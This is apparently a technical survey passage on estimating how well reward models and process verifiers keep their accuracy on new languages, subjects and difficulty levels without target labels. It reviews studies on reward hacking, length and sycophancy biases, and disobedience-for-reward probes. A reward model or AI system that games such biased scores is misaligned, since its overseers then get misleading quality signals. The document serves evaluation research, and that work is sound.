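A confidence threshold uses one number per example, but another model could use the whole example. In *Predicting generalization performance with correctness discriminators*, Yao and Koller (2023) trained such models, called discriminators, to judge whether a parser's output is correct. A parser turns a sentence into a formal representation of its structure or meaning. For each task, they trained five discriminators on correct examples from the parser's training data and on mistakes the parser had made earlier in its training. The upper estimate of accuracy is the share of outputs that at least one discriminator accepts, and the lower estimate is the share that all five accept.

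The parser's true accuracy was 22.9% on one test of unfamiliar sentence structures. Thresholded confidence gave an estimate of 56.9%, while the discriminators gave a range of 22.4% to 36.1%. Across two types of discriminator and five semantic parsing datasets, the true accuracy fell inside the range in nine of the ten cases and just outside it in the other.

This would be harder for a reward model. Each sentence in these tasks has one correct parse, so the discriminator can learn a fixed rule. To predict whether a reward model chose the better of two responses, a discriminator has to determine which response is better, which makes it a second reward model. If it was trained on the same English judgments, it may fail on the same Turkish pairs as the first.

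In *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023) learn from results on other tasks instead. They record the distribution of a language model's confidence on each of many labelled datasets, then train a small model to predict accuracy from that distribution. On average, its estimates for new datasets were as good as testing on 40 labelled examples. At a true accuracy of 70%, an estimate from 40 examples has a standard error of about 7 points, so the method is useful but not precise. In two of the 12 settings, the estimates were only as good as testing on fewer than 16 examples, and Fu and colleagues found no method that was reliable in all 12. A team that already has labelled results in many languages could try this with a reward model.

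*Operadic consistency* (2026) predicts a language model's accuracy from how consistently it answers questions that require several steps. The predictions were within 3 points of the true accuracy on average, with a worst error of 13. However, the researchers fitted them using the true accuracies of eleven other models on the same dataset. The method therefore makes it easy to evaluate a new model on a target that already has labels, but it can't be used to evaluate any model on a new target.

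### Agreement-on-the-line

When researchers plot many models' accuracy on a source against their accuracy on a target, the points often lie close to a straight line. The line would predict target accuracy, but fitting it takes target labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the agreement between pairs of neural networks often lies on almost the same line, and measuring agreement takes no labels. To apply this to reward models, a team would:

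1. Train several reward models on the source judgments.
2. For every two of them, measure how often they make the same choice on source pairs and how often on target pairs.
3. Convert these shares with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, and fit a line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement on target}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement on source}) + b.$$

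4. Put a reward model's source accuracy into the same equation to get its target accuracy.

Suppose the fitted line has $a = 0.9$ and $b = -0.3$, so that two models that agree on 90% of source pairs agree on about 80% of target pairs. If a reward model has 80% source accuracy, the probit of that accuracy is 0.842. The line maps this to $0.9 \times 0.842 - 0.3 = 0.458$, which corresponds to a target accuracy of about 68%.

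The probit scale makes the relationship closer to linear. The lines for accuracy and agreement can be very close. For satellite images from later years and other regions, the slope was 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement. Where the linear relationships held, the average error of the estimates was at most 2 points.

A team can also see from the unlabelled data when it shouldn't trust the estimate, because the agreements don't lie on a line. On images of tumour tissue from a different hospital, neither the agreements nor the accuracies lay on a line. Baek and colleagues can't fully explain why the lines match. Other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, often had straight lines too, but with different slopes for accuracy and agreement.

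### How to vary a fine-tuned ensemble

The original experiments mostly used networks trained from scratch, which end up quite different from one another. Reward models start from the same heavily trained language model and change little during fine-tuning, so they may make the same mistakes on the target data. They would then agree too often there, and the line would predict too small a drop in accuracy.

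*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested three ways to make fine-tuned models differ. Each copy got either a different random starting point for the linear layer on top of the network, a different order of the same training data, or a different 10% of the data. The paper also varied the length of training, because fitting a line requires models with different source accuracies. The table shows the average error as a percentage of true performance, so an error of 10% means 7 points if the true accuracy is 70%.

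| What differs between copies | Corrupted photos | Questions about Amazon reviews | Questions about Reddit posts | Inference between sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point of the linear layer | 14.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Order of the data | 37.0 | 10.3 | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| Subset of the data | 35.9 | 16.2 | 13.9 | 15.5 |

Only the random linear layer reliably produced matching lines. A scalar reward model has this kind of layer, so the method would be easy to apply. A team could also combine different base models. Eleven language models, from the small GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, fell on one line after fine-tuning, even though their pretraining data differed.

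With ensembles varied in these ways, the method's error was 3.5% on questions about Reddit posts, compared with 19.1% for thresholded confidence. On new photographs of ImageNet objects, thresholded confidence did better, with an error of 3.0% against 8.4%. These comparisons exclude shifts where the agreements did not lie close to a line. The exclusion is fair because the method includes a warning for such cases, but the figures don't apply to every target a team might face. The paper also found that the method fails on models without any fine-tuning, and nobody appears to have published a test of it on reward models.

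### Tests on more kinds of shift

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten label-free methods on 29 shifts with 1,444 trained models. For each shift, they measured the rank correlation between each method's estimates and the models' true accuracies.

| Target | Thresholded confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Photos with artificial noise or blur | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Amazon reviews by new reviewers | 0.75 | 0.81 |
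| Toxic comments about different demographic groups | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Tumour tissue from another hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Hair colour of blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Chest X-rays of ill women | 0.05 | −0.53 |

Both methods did well on artificial noise, which is mostly what earlier papers had tested. The results on the two text datasets are encouraging, but ranking models well doesn't show that the estimated accuracies are close to the true ones. When target accuracy rises linearly with source accuracy, ranking the models by source accuracy would also work well.

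The failures in the last two rows probably come from misleading correlations in the training data. Most blond people in that data were women, so the models learned to use sex as a clue to hair colour and confidently classified blond men as not blond. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) reports another failure, this time on networks of connected items. A label-free estimate tracked accuracy fairly well under artificial shifts but was too high on two real datasets.

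### Reward models with the same bias

Length is the most obvious misleading clue for reward models. Suppose the longer response is better in 80% of English pairs but only 60% of Turkish ones, and every reward model in an ensemble nearly always picks the longer response. Any two of the models then agree on perhaps 95% of pairs in both languages. Because agreement is the same in the target as in the source, the method predicts about 80% accuracy in Turkish, when the true figure is about 60%. A poor linear fit would normally warn of a bad estimate, but here the points fit the line well. Thresholded confidence also predicts about 80% if the differences in length, and therefore the margins, are as large in Turkish as in English.

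Thresholded confidence can handle a milder bias. Garg and colleagues analyse a simple judge that combines a genuine clue with a misleading one. When the clues agree, the margin is large and the choice is right. All the small margins come from examples where the clues conflict, so as conflicts become more common, the share of examples below the threshold rises in proportion to the error rate. Their proof that the estimate is then correct assumes that the genuine clue has the same distribution in both settings. The result for blond men suggests that real networks can be very confident even when the clues conflict.

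Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show more generally why agreement can't rule out a common mistake. Suppose each of $J$ reward models has an error $c + u_j$, where $c$ is common to all of them and $u_j$ is its own independent error. Then

$$\text{variance of the average error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

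Disagreement doesn't depend on $c$, so one ensemble can disagree more than another and still be more accurate. With five reward models, $\mathrm{Var}(c) = 1$ and $\mathrm{Var}(u) = 0.25$, disagreement is 0.2 and the average score has an error variance of 1.05. With $\mathrm{Var}(c) = 0$ and $\mathrm{Var}(u) = 4$, disagreement is 16 times as high, at 3.2, but the error variance is lower, at 0.8.

No statistic of the scores can recover $c$, because adding some quantity to the true quality of each response and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores the same. Afrin and Shihab conclude that the team needs some outside measure of quality. They also cite a 2022 study of reward models by Gleave and Irving, which found that uncertainty estimated from an ensemble was only weakly related to actual error.

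Reward models have common biases in practice. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47 between score and length, even in reward models trained to avoid length bias. Some of this correlation may be legitimate, since longer answers can be better. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) lists other biases in the best current reward models, including a preference for responses that agree with the user. Language models have common errors too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. With only two responses to choose from, models that are wrong always pick the same one. In the same paper, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model.

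A team can check for known biases without labels. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several with simple counts, such as the number of characters, paragraph breaks and exclamation marks in a response. If the reward model picks the longer response in 75% of English pairs and 95% of Turkish pairs, its behavior has changed, but the team needs Turkish raters to determine whether the change is a mistake.

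### What an out-of-distribution flag means

Out-of-distribution detection asks whether an example looks unlike the training data. LeVine and colleagues used the energy score,

$$-\log\big(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}\big),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reward model's scores for the two responses, and a higher value means a less familiar example. Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 give an energy of about −1.57. Scores of −1.0 and −1.8 give about 0.63, so the detector treats this pair as much less familiar. But the margin is 0.8 in both cases, and the reward model is equally confident in its choice.

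The detector was also unreliable on translated text. With its threshold set to classify 95% of one group correctly, it misclassified 60% to 71% of the other. It worked better on severely garbled text, which a person could easily recognize without a detector.

Even a perfect detector wouldn't estimate accuracy. It could flag every Turkish pair even if the reward model ranked the responses in those pairs as accurately as it does in English ones. It would also miss a change in the raters' standard. A flag rate of 40% therefore doesn't show how much accuracy has fallen unless someone labels some of the flagged examples.

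Flags are still useful for deciding which examples to label or to send to a person instead of the reward model. They can also reveal gradual change during use. A 2025 survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, recommends tracking the distribution of scores and the disagreement among verifiers as the language model's responses drift away from the reward model's training data.

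### Predicting the score a reward model will give

A prediction of a reward model's score can be mistaken for a prediction of quality. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) predict the average score that a language model's responses to a prompt will get, before the language model has written any. They had each of five language models write 32 responses to each of 4,000 prompts, and averaged the reward model's scores for each set of 32. They then used half the prompts to fit a linear model that predicts these averages from a numerical representation of the prompt alone.

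For the OpenAssistant reward model, one of three that Hasanaliyev and colleagues studied, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variance in average scores on the other prompts. This is surprising because Bradley-Terry training leaves the level of the scores for each prompt arbitrary. The researchers suggest that reward models may learn a single scale because they train on many prompts with few responses to each. The predictions were weaker within a single category, explaining only 19% to 34% of the variance for mathematics.

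LeVine and colleagues tested the same OpenAssistant reward model, and it made many mistakes even on English summaries. Predicting its scores perfectly would reproduce those mistakes. If Turkish raters had the opposite preferences, the model's scores would be just as predictable even though its accuracy would change completely.

Hasanaliyev and colleagues used the predictions to send each prompt to the language model with the highest predicted score, adjusted for cost. This earned higher rewards than always using the model that does best in the prompt's category. However, they also used the reward model to measure success. If it overrates long answers in Turkish, the system will learn to send Turkish prompts to the wordiest language model, and the measured results will improve.

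## Rehearsing the shift on substitute tasks and smaller models

Unlabelled scores can't reveal a mistake that every reward model shares. Labels could, but for some targets nobody can supply them. For example, few people could say which of two plans for AI safety research is better, though most can judge a shopping list for a healthy meal. A team with such a target can rehearse by finding a similar shift that has reliable labels on both sides, measuring how well a reward model transfers there, and using the result as a forecast. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, compare this to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel.

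The forecast assumes that the substitute's labels are correct and that the rehearsal uses the same base model, training method and kind of source data as the real reward model. It also assumes that whatever would mislead the reward model on the real target would mislead it in the rehearsal, and this assumption is the most likely to fail.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a reward model has learned to prefer longer answers instead of better ones, and that a model without this flaw passes the rehearsal 90% of the time. If the better answers in the substitute task are often the shorter ones, so that a model with the flaw passes only 10% of the time, a pass lowers the chance that the team's model has the flaw from 50% to 10%. If longer answers are still usually better in the substitute task, both kinds of model pass 90% of the time, and a pass leaves the chance at 50%. This holds even if the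 second rehearsal looks as demanding as the first, for example because it changes the language.

### Extreme and probing shifts

Clymer and colleagues built 69 shifts and tested reward models based on LLaMA, a family of language models from 2023. Most of their results are for the 30-billion-parameter version, fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The shifts fall into eight categories. Six are "extreme", meaning that source and target are far apart in skill, difficulty, response quality, language or format, context, or similarity to ordinary internet text. The other two are "probing" and test for particular mistakes, such as preferring long answers or agreeing with the user. ChatGPT wrote all or part of most of the datasets. A student checked samples from seven of the datasets and agreed with 94% of the labels.

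To separate poor transfer from a base model's plain ignorance, Clymer and colleagues measure elicitation,

$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{S}{T},$$

where $S$ is accuracy on the target after training on the source and $T$ is the accuracy of the best model they could train on target data. These are the two quantities in the target drop, divided instead of subtracted. A reward model trained on Python problems got 84% of US history pairs right. Training on history itself gave about 97%, so elicitation was $0.84/0.97$, or 87%.

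They describe elicitation as the share of pairs a model gets right out of those it is capable of getting right. The measure slightly overstates this share, because its derivation assumes that a model never gets a pair right by luck. A coin toss would score $0.50/0.97$, or 52%, on the history questions. The useful part of the scale therefore runs from about 50% to 100%, and the history result is roughly three quarters of the way up that range.

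Average elicitation was 85% on the extreme shifts and 53%, about chance, on the probing ones. The table shows results for reward models trained on ordinary skills and tested on probing targets. "Base model" is the accuracy of choosing the response to which the untuned language model assigns higher probability.

| Source | Target | Accuracy | Base model | Trained on target | Elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
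| Python problems | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% | 63% |
| Python problems | Requests for a wrong answer | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% | 45% |
| Mathematics | Offers of a reward for disobeying | 45.6% | 48.3% | 91.9% | 50% |
| US history | Requests for an unhelpful answer | 12.4% | 13.8% | 100% | 12% |
| Visual-pattern puzzles | Puzzles that invite a typical human error | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100% | 13% |
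| Visual-pattern puzzles | Sycophantic mimicry | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% | 98% |

In a simplified example of the reward offers, the prompt asks for an animal that barks, forbids capital letters, and mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. A reward model trained on general instructions and exam questions often scored the answer that broke the instruction higher. Based on the published figures, it ranked about half of these pairs correctly, so it had little overall preference for answers that followed the instruction.

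A team that had rehearsed only on the shift from Python to history would have expected its reward model to favor answers that followed instructions almost anywhere. The rehearsal looked like a hard test because the subjects are so different, but in both subjects the answer that followed instructions was also accurate and natural-sounding. The team therefore couldn't tell whether the reward model was favoring answers because they followed instructions or because they sounded right.

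A few stray examples in the source data can also make a rehearsal misleading. When Clymer and colleagues replaced about six of 650 source examples with examples from the target, accuracy on sycophantic mimicry rose sharply. If a few source examples happen to resemble the substitute task but none resemble the real target, the forecast will be far too optimistic. Some failures are harder to fix. A reward model trained mostly on pairs where the shorter answer was better kept preferring short answers even when 10% of its training pairs showed the opposite.

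### Does the substitute share the cause?

More recent experiments show that superficially similar shifts can have very different effects. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. They added an irrelevant feature to one of the two solutions at random. The methods they compared included a simple classifier trained on easy statements about which number is larger, and several that use no labels.

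Changing the tense of the solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 2 points, and adding stray punctuation changed it by less than 5. Stating that some character agreed with the solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. All three changes add a feature unrelated to the truth, so a team might have treated any one of them as a rehearsal for the others. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the effects differ because of salience, which is how prominently the language model represents each feature. In another test, the methods were supposed to classify political statements by whether they were factually correct, but nearly all of them sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

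These methods read a language model's judgments of truth and don't train a reward model, but the lesson for rehearsals should carry over. A good substitute needs a distraction about as strong as the one in the real target, and that strength is hard to judge when the target has no labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that a method may fail in such a setting without anyone noticing until the consequences are serious.

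### Prediction from the base model's own preferences

Transfer across the 69 shifts was strongly related to the base model's accuracy before any fine-tuning. For each response $y$ to a prompt $x$, Clymer and colleagues computed the average log-probability of its tokens,

$$L(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

and counted how often the better response had the higher value. This accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with the trained reward model's accuracy on the target. The two also made similar mistakes. The reward model agreed with the base model's choice on 70% of target pairs and with the correct label on only 66%, so it was a better predictor of which text is probable than of which text follows the instruction.

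The base model's capability on the target barely predicted generalization, with a correlation below 0.07. But capability was close to 100% on nearly every target, so it varied too little to show a strong correlation. It would probably matter more for a language the base model barely knows, where the studies of low-resource languages found accuracy close to chance.

In most of the source datasets behind the correlation of 0.7, the better response was also the more probable one. When Clymer and colleagues added sources where the base model's choice was usually wrong, the correlation disappeared. It would have become negative if reward models simply learned whether to prefer probable or improbable text. Clymer and colleagues suggest instead that fine-tuning picks up features common in pretraining, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, though they consider their evidence weak.

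Measuring the base model's accuracy on the target requires target labels. Without them, a team can still consider whether the best answers on the target are likely to sound unusual. If so, it should rehearse on labelled pairs where the right answer is the less probable one.

Nobody appears to have repeated the full set of shifts on newer reward models, but the base model still clearly influences them. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Models built on Llama ranked words about achievement and freedom relatively high, and models built on Gemma did the same for words about love and friendship. The log-probabilities of the underlying language models differed in the same way.

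Christian and colleagues then trained reward models on both bases with identical data. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more, and reward models built on Qwen still differed from the others. The sources in the 2023 experiments had only hundreds of examples, so the correlation of 0.7 may well be too high for a reward model with a large training set. One-word answers are also an unusual way to test a reward model.

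A base model's preferences don't help when the standard is one the model would never predict. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tests this with an arbitrary rule that poems mentioning the sun are better. The paper's method, which looks for labels that are consistent according to a language model, did no better than chance. Local tastes in a new market could be just as hard to predict.

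### From easy examples to hard ones

When a target task is too hard for raters to judge, the natural way to rehearse the shift is to train the reward model on easy examples and test it on harder ones that someone can still check. The LLaMA results were mixed. A reward model trained on easy visual-pattern puzzles got 75% of much harder ones right, but one trained on easy coding problems was slightly worse at judging hard ones than the untuned base model.

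Newer studies mostly find that the benefit shrinks as the gap in difficulty grows. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) divided questions into ten difficulty levels and trained Qwen2.5 14B on one level at a time. On a broad exam benchmark, a model trained on the easiest level did well on neighbouring levels, but its performance dropped quickly as questions got harder and was poor from about the middle of the scale upwards. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics problems of levels 1 and 2 consistently improved results on level 3, but the gains plateaued as problems became harder.

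Both studies tested models that answer questions, and judging an answer may transfer differently from producing one. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* reports the same kind of decline for verifiers. Process reward models trained on school and ordinary competition mathematics became less accurate on problems at the level of AIME, a harder competition. Even so, on harder tasks, choosing the answer whose solutions had the highest total score beat choosing the most common answer by 8–10%. A reward model that is expected to lose accuracy may therefore still improve downstream results.

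In both question-answering studies, a single rehearsal from easy to medium problems would have overestimated accuracy on hard ones. Testing several difficulty levels is better because it shows whether accuracy is still falling at the hardest level raters can label. If it is, the team should expect it to fall further on the real target.

Testing on harder tasks doesn't show how a model will handle other changes. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easy instances of a procedure usually helped with harder ones written in the same form, but had almost no benefit or even hurt when the same procedure was written in a different form. A team whose target is both harder and written differently needs a substitute task that differs in both ways.

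### Training on a weaker model's judgments

Researchers can also rehearse the case where raters understand less than the model they judge. In weak-to-strong generalization, a small model stands in for the raters. Researchers train it on correct labels, have it label new examples, and train a larger model on those imperfect labels. They can then check the larger model against the correct labels, which nobody could do for a model that had actually surpassed its raters.

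The usual measure is the performance gap recovered,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak teacher}},$$

where the ceiling is the larger model trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 65%, the student has recovered a quarter of the gap.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* applies this to reward models, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to teach one with 8 billion, and a similar pair from Qwen. It uses three datasets of helpfulness judgments and three of harmlessness judgments. Students taught in the simplest way averaged 1.01 points below the ceiling on the dataset they had trained on, but 6.37 points below it on the other datasets in the same category. A rehearsal that changed the teacher but kept the dataset would have missed most of the loss.

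Weak labels accounted for only 1.15 of the 6.37 points lost. A large reward model trained on correct source labels would still have lost the other 5.22. The paper's remedy, which keeps the student's internal representations close to the base model's, reduced the average loss to 5.45 points. It therefore left the loss from moving between datasets almost unchanged, so a weak-to-strong experiment can't replace a test of that move.

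Performance gap recovered (PGR) can be misleading when the weak teacher's score is close to the ceiling. One method had a PGR of 1,538% on a harmlessness dataset where the gap was less than a tenth of a point. On another harmlessness dataset, the same method's student scored slightly worse than the weak teacher.

### Prediction from smaller models

Rehearsing a shift takes less compute with a small model, and across the 69 shifts, small models' accuracy predicted that of large models rather well. The table gives the correlation between each model's accuracy on the target and that of LLaMA-30B. The last column gives the typical prediction error these correlations would imply if accuracies across shifts had a standard deviation of 20 points.

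| Smaller model | Correlation with LLaMA-30B | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 0.74 | 13 points |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.90 | 9 points |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.95 | 6 points |

Part of the agreement between small and large models comes from mixing easy and difficult shifts. Reward models tended to do well on extreme shifts and badly on probing ones, and that contrast alone raises the correlation. A small model may be worse at ranking several shifts of the same kind. Even when the ranking is right, its accuracy can underestimate a larger model's, because larger models did better on the extreme shifts.

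Clymer and colleagues note that all their models are within a factor of ten in size, so the correlations may not hold over larger gaps. The smallest model is also a separate reproduction of LLaMA, so its lower figure could reflect different pretraining as well as size. In one of Canavan and colleagues' tests, a classifier trained on easy statements had to rank safe computer commands above malicious ones. It ranked a random pair correctly 87% of the time with Llama 3.1 70B but only 67% of the time with the 8B version, so a rehearsal on the smaller model would have greatly underestimated the larger one's performance.

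Results may not carry over between model families either. Christian and colleagues' reward models differed by family even when trained on the same data, and the difference between the Llama and Gemma language models generally grew with size. In the weak-to-strong results, the simplest students' gains over their teachers correlated at about 0.63 between Llama and Qwen across the 12 moves between datasets. This is only a rough check, because with so few moves the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. On the move from HelpSteer3 to UltraFeedback, the gain was 4.80 points for Llama and 0.17 for Qwen.

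A training method that works on small models can fail on a large one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents search for better weak-to-strong methods using Qwen models with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. On chat preferences, the agents' best method reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best method tuned by people. But when the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy rose by only 0.5 points, within the noise. The method relied on the base model's preferences between responses, and the researchers attribute the poor result to those preferences being weak. The data and training system also changed, and the agents had picked their methods after many attempts on the small models, so size may not be the main reason.

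Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had more success. They looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, then applied the best method for each to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvements persisted in all ten cases, including four where the larger model came from another family. However, the models were not reward models, and the size gaps were again below a factor of ten. They also tested only whether each method still helped, which is easier to predict than a reward model's accuracy on a new target.

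Small models are therefore most useful for trying many substitute tasks with little compute. Once a team has found the few that cause problems, it should repeat those with the base model it means to deploy.

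## Moving verifiers to unseen subject domains

People have labelled far more reasoning steps in mathematics than in law or medicine, so most process reward models are trained on mathematical data. A team that wants to check legal answers may have only a mathematical verifier available. Whether it will work depends on how much of the checking is the same in both subjects.

### Checking skills and subject knowledge

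Contradictions can appear in answers on any subject, and a verifier can catch them by comparing parts of the answer. Step 2 of a mathematics solution might find that a tank holds 240 litres, while step 4 uses 420 litres for the same tank. A legal answer might date an accident to March 2019 in one paragraph and March 2021 in another. Signs of careful work, such as checking a result against the original question, can also appear in any subject.

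A legal answer might read: "The accident happened in March 2019. Claims must begin within six years. The claimant sued in January 2024, so the claim is in time." The steps are consistent and the arithmetic is right, but the usual limit for personal injury in England is three years. Six years is the limit for breach of contract. A verifier trained on mathematics can catch this error only if its base model already has the legal knowledge.

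Subjects also differ in what counts as support for a claim. In mathematics, checking a formula on the first thousand integers doesn't prove it, but a randomized trial with a thousand patients can be strong evidence that a drug works. A verifier that learned from mathematics to reject any general conclusion drawn from cases would also reject many sound medical conclusions.

### Mathematical verifiers in fourteen subjects

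*VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested verifiers on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. A language model wrote several solutions to each question, and each solution voted for its answer with a weight equal to the verifier's score. If three solutions answer B with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and two answer C with scores of 0.7 and 0.8, a majority vote picks B, but the weighted vote picks C by 1.5 to 0.9. A verifier that gave every solution the same score would produce the same result as a majority vote, so a gain near zero over majority voting means the scores added nothing.

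The table shows the accuracy of the ordinary vote with 16 solutions, and the points that two open mathematical verifiers added.

| Subject | Ordinary vote | Math-Shepherd | Qwen-2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.40 | +1.73 | +4.80 |
| Physics | 58.53 | +3.34 | +2.94 |
| Chemistry | 58.67 | +1.46 | +2.00 |
| Biology | 75.38 | 0.00 | +0.31 |
| Psychology | 61.60 | −0.13 | +0.67 |
| Law | 35.93 | +1.31 | +0.35 |
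| History | 49.20 | +0.67 | +0.20 |
| Philosophy | 44.83 | −0.13 | +0.34 |

Both verifiers helped in physics and chemistry, where solutions contain a lot of calculation, and helped much less in other subjects. With about 150 questions per subject, the Qwen verifier's gain in law amounts to half a question. In best-of-n selection, which chooses an answer by verifier score alone, the mathematical verifiers didn't beat ordinary majority voting outside mathematics, even in the subjects closest to it.

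Zeng and colleagues then fine-tuned a mathematical verifier on 84,098 solutions to questions from all 14 subjects. A larger language model labelled the steps, and a manual check suggested that about 75% of the solutions had correct labels. Without the reference answers and the definitions of good and bad steps, the labelling model's agreement with people on solutions it had previously marked correct fell from 83% to 7%. A team without an answer key in its new subject may therefore struggle to label solutions this way.

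The resulting verifier, VersaPRM, gained 7.9% in law, compared with 1.3% for the Qwen verifier. That difference is a target drop, not a sign of transfer, because VersaPRM had trained on law questions. A verifier fine-tuned only on the mathematics questions did worse than one fine-tuned on an equal number from all subjects, so familiarity with the multiple-choice format can't explain VersaPRM's gains. Starting from a mathematical verifier instead of the plain language model improved results in mathematics but made little difference elsewhere, so earlier training in checking mathematics apparently added little in other subjects beyond what the mixed data already provided.

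*ContextPRM* (2025) describes an attempt to train a process reward model mainly in the skills that any subject needs. The model reads the question, the previous step and the current step, whereas an ordinary process reward model reads every step so far. It predicts whether the current step is a proper continuation, so each step of a solution becomes a separate training example. The solutions came from VersaPRM, but GPT-4o mini relabelled them, marking a step as bad if it was false, was irrelevant or didn't follow. It found a bad step in a quarter of the solutions that had previously counted as entirely correct.

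In the nine subjects furthest from mathematics, the new verifier gained 6.5% over the ordinary vote, compared with 2.2% for VersaPRM and 0.5% for other mathematical verifiers. Even a version trained on one non-mathematical subject beat VersaPRM. In mathematics, the new verifier lost 2.2%. These results suggest that a verifier can learn a good deal about general reasoning, but the labels also covered factual errors, so they don't separate coherence from factual knowledge. A verifier that had learned only coherence would still accept the answer with the six-year limit.

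### The best type of verifier can change too

A team that uses mathematical benchmarks to choose a type of verifier may also choose the wrong one for other subjects. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared four types, which score either each step or only the whole solution, and either give a number directly or write a critique first. In mathematics, scoring each step helped the verifiers that give a number directly. Across the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro it made no clear difference, and the best verifier wrote a critique and scored only the whole solution.

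Lee and colleagues attribute part of this to longer solutions. A process reward model usually gives a solution the score of its worst step. If it wrongly flags each correct step with an independent probability of 3%, it will flag at least one step in 14% of correct five-step solutions and 46% of correct twenty-step ones. In one benchmark, 15.3% of the mathematical solutions also contained a real mistake that a later step repaired, and the process reward models performed particularly badly on them.

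The verifiers that write critiques also did much better than the others on separate medical and law exams. But MMLU-Pro includes health and law, so these exams did not test the verifiers on new subjects.

### Between mathematics and code

Mathematical verifiers have done much better on code. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one process reward model on mathematics and another on code, both from the language model Qwen2.5-72B. Each reward model then chose one of eight programs for each problem, or one of four when QwQ wrote the programs. These are the average scores over four code benchmarks.

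| Model that wrote the programs | Majority vote | Mathematical verifier | Code verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

On the individual benchmarks, the mathematical verifier won eight of the twelve comparisons, the code verifier won two, and they tied on two. Chen and colleagues suggest that both verifiers prefer similar patterns of response, such as solutions that rethink an earlier step. To measure this, they multiplied each weight of a language model by its gradient on a response, which gives a vector of how much each weight mattered. The similarity between the vectors for mathematics and code responses was 26.75 before selection and 30.95 when each subject's own verifier had selected the responses.

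This is weak evidence for the explanation because it doesn't include code selected by the mathematical verifier, which is the case that needs explaining. Responses might also become more similar just by being longer or tidier. Chen and colleagues also filtered the mathematics labels, keeping only steps where several language models agreed on the location of the error. Language models annotated the code too, but apparently without this filter, so the code verifier may have been easy to match.

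In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) found much less consistent transfer. They trained reward models on conversation, mathematics and code, and used each model to pick the best of 64 responses. Some models learned only from labels for whole responses, while others also learned from labels for individual steps, which were available only for mathematics. The step labels helped on mathematics at every model size. At 9 billion parameters, they also helped on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, but hurt on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. At 32 billion, they hurt on LiveCodeBench and helped on GPQA.

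This reversal could be a real effect of size, or noise around an effect close to zero. It also contradicts the previous result less than it seems to. Both of Hou and colleagues' reward models had learned from labelled code, so their comparison tests whether mathematical step labels add anything to code labels. Chen and colleagues tested whether mathematical labels can replace code labels. Mathematical labels could be a good replacement and still add very little when code labels are already available.

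### Better judgment of conversation after training on code

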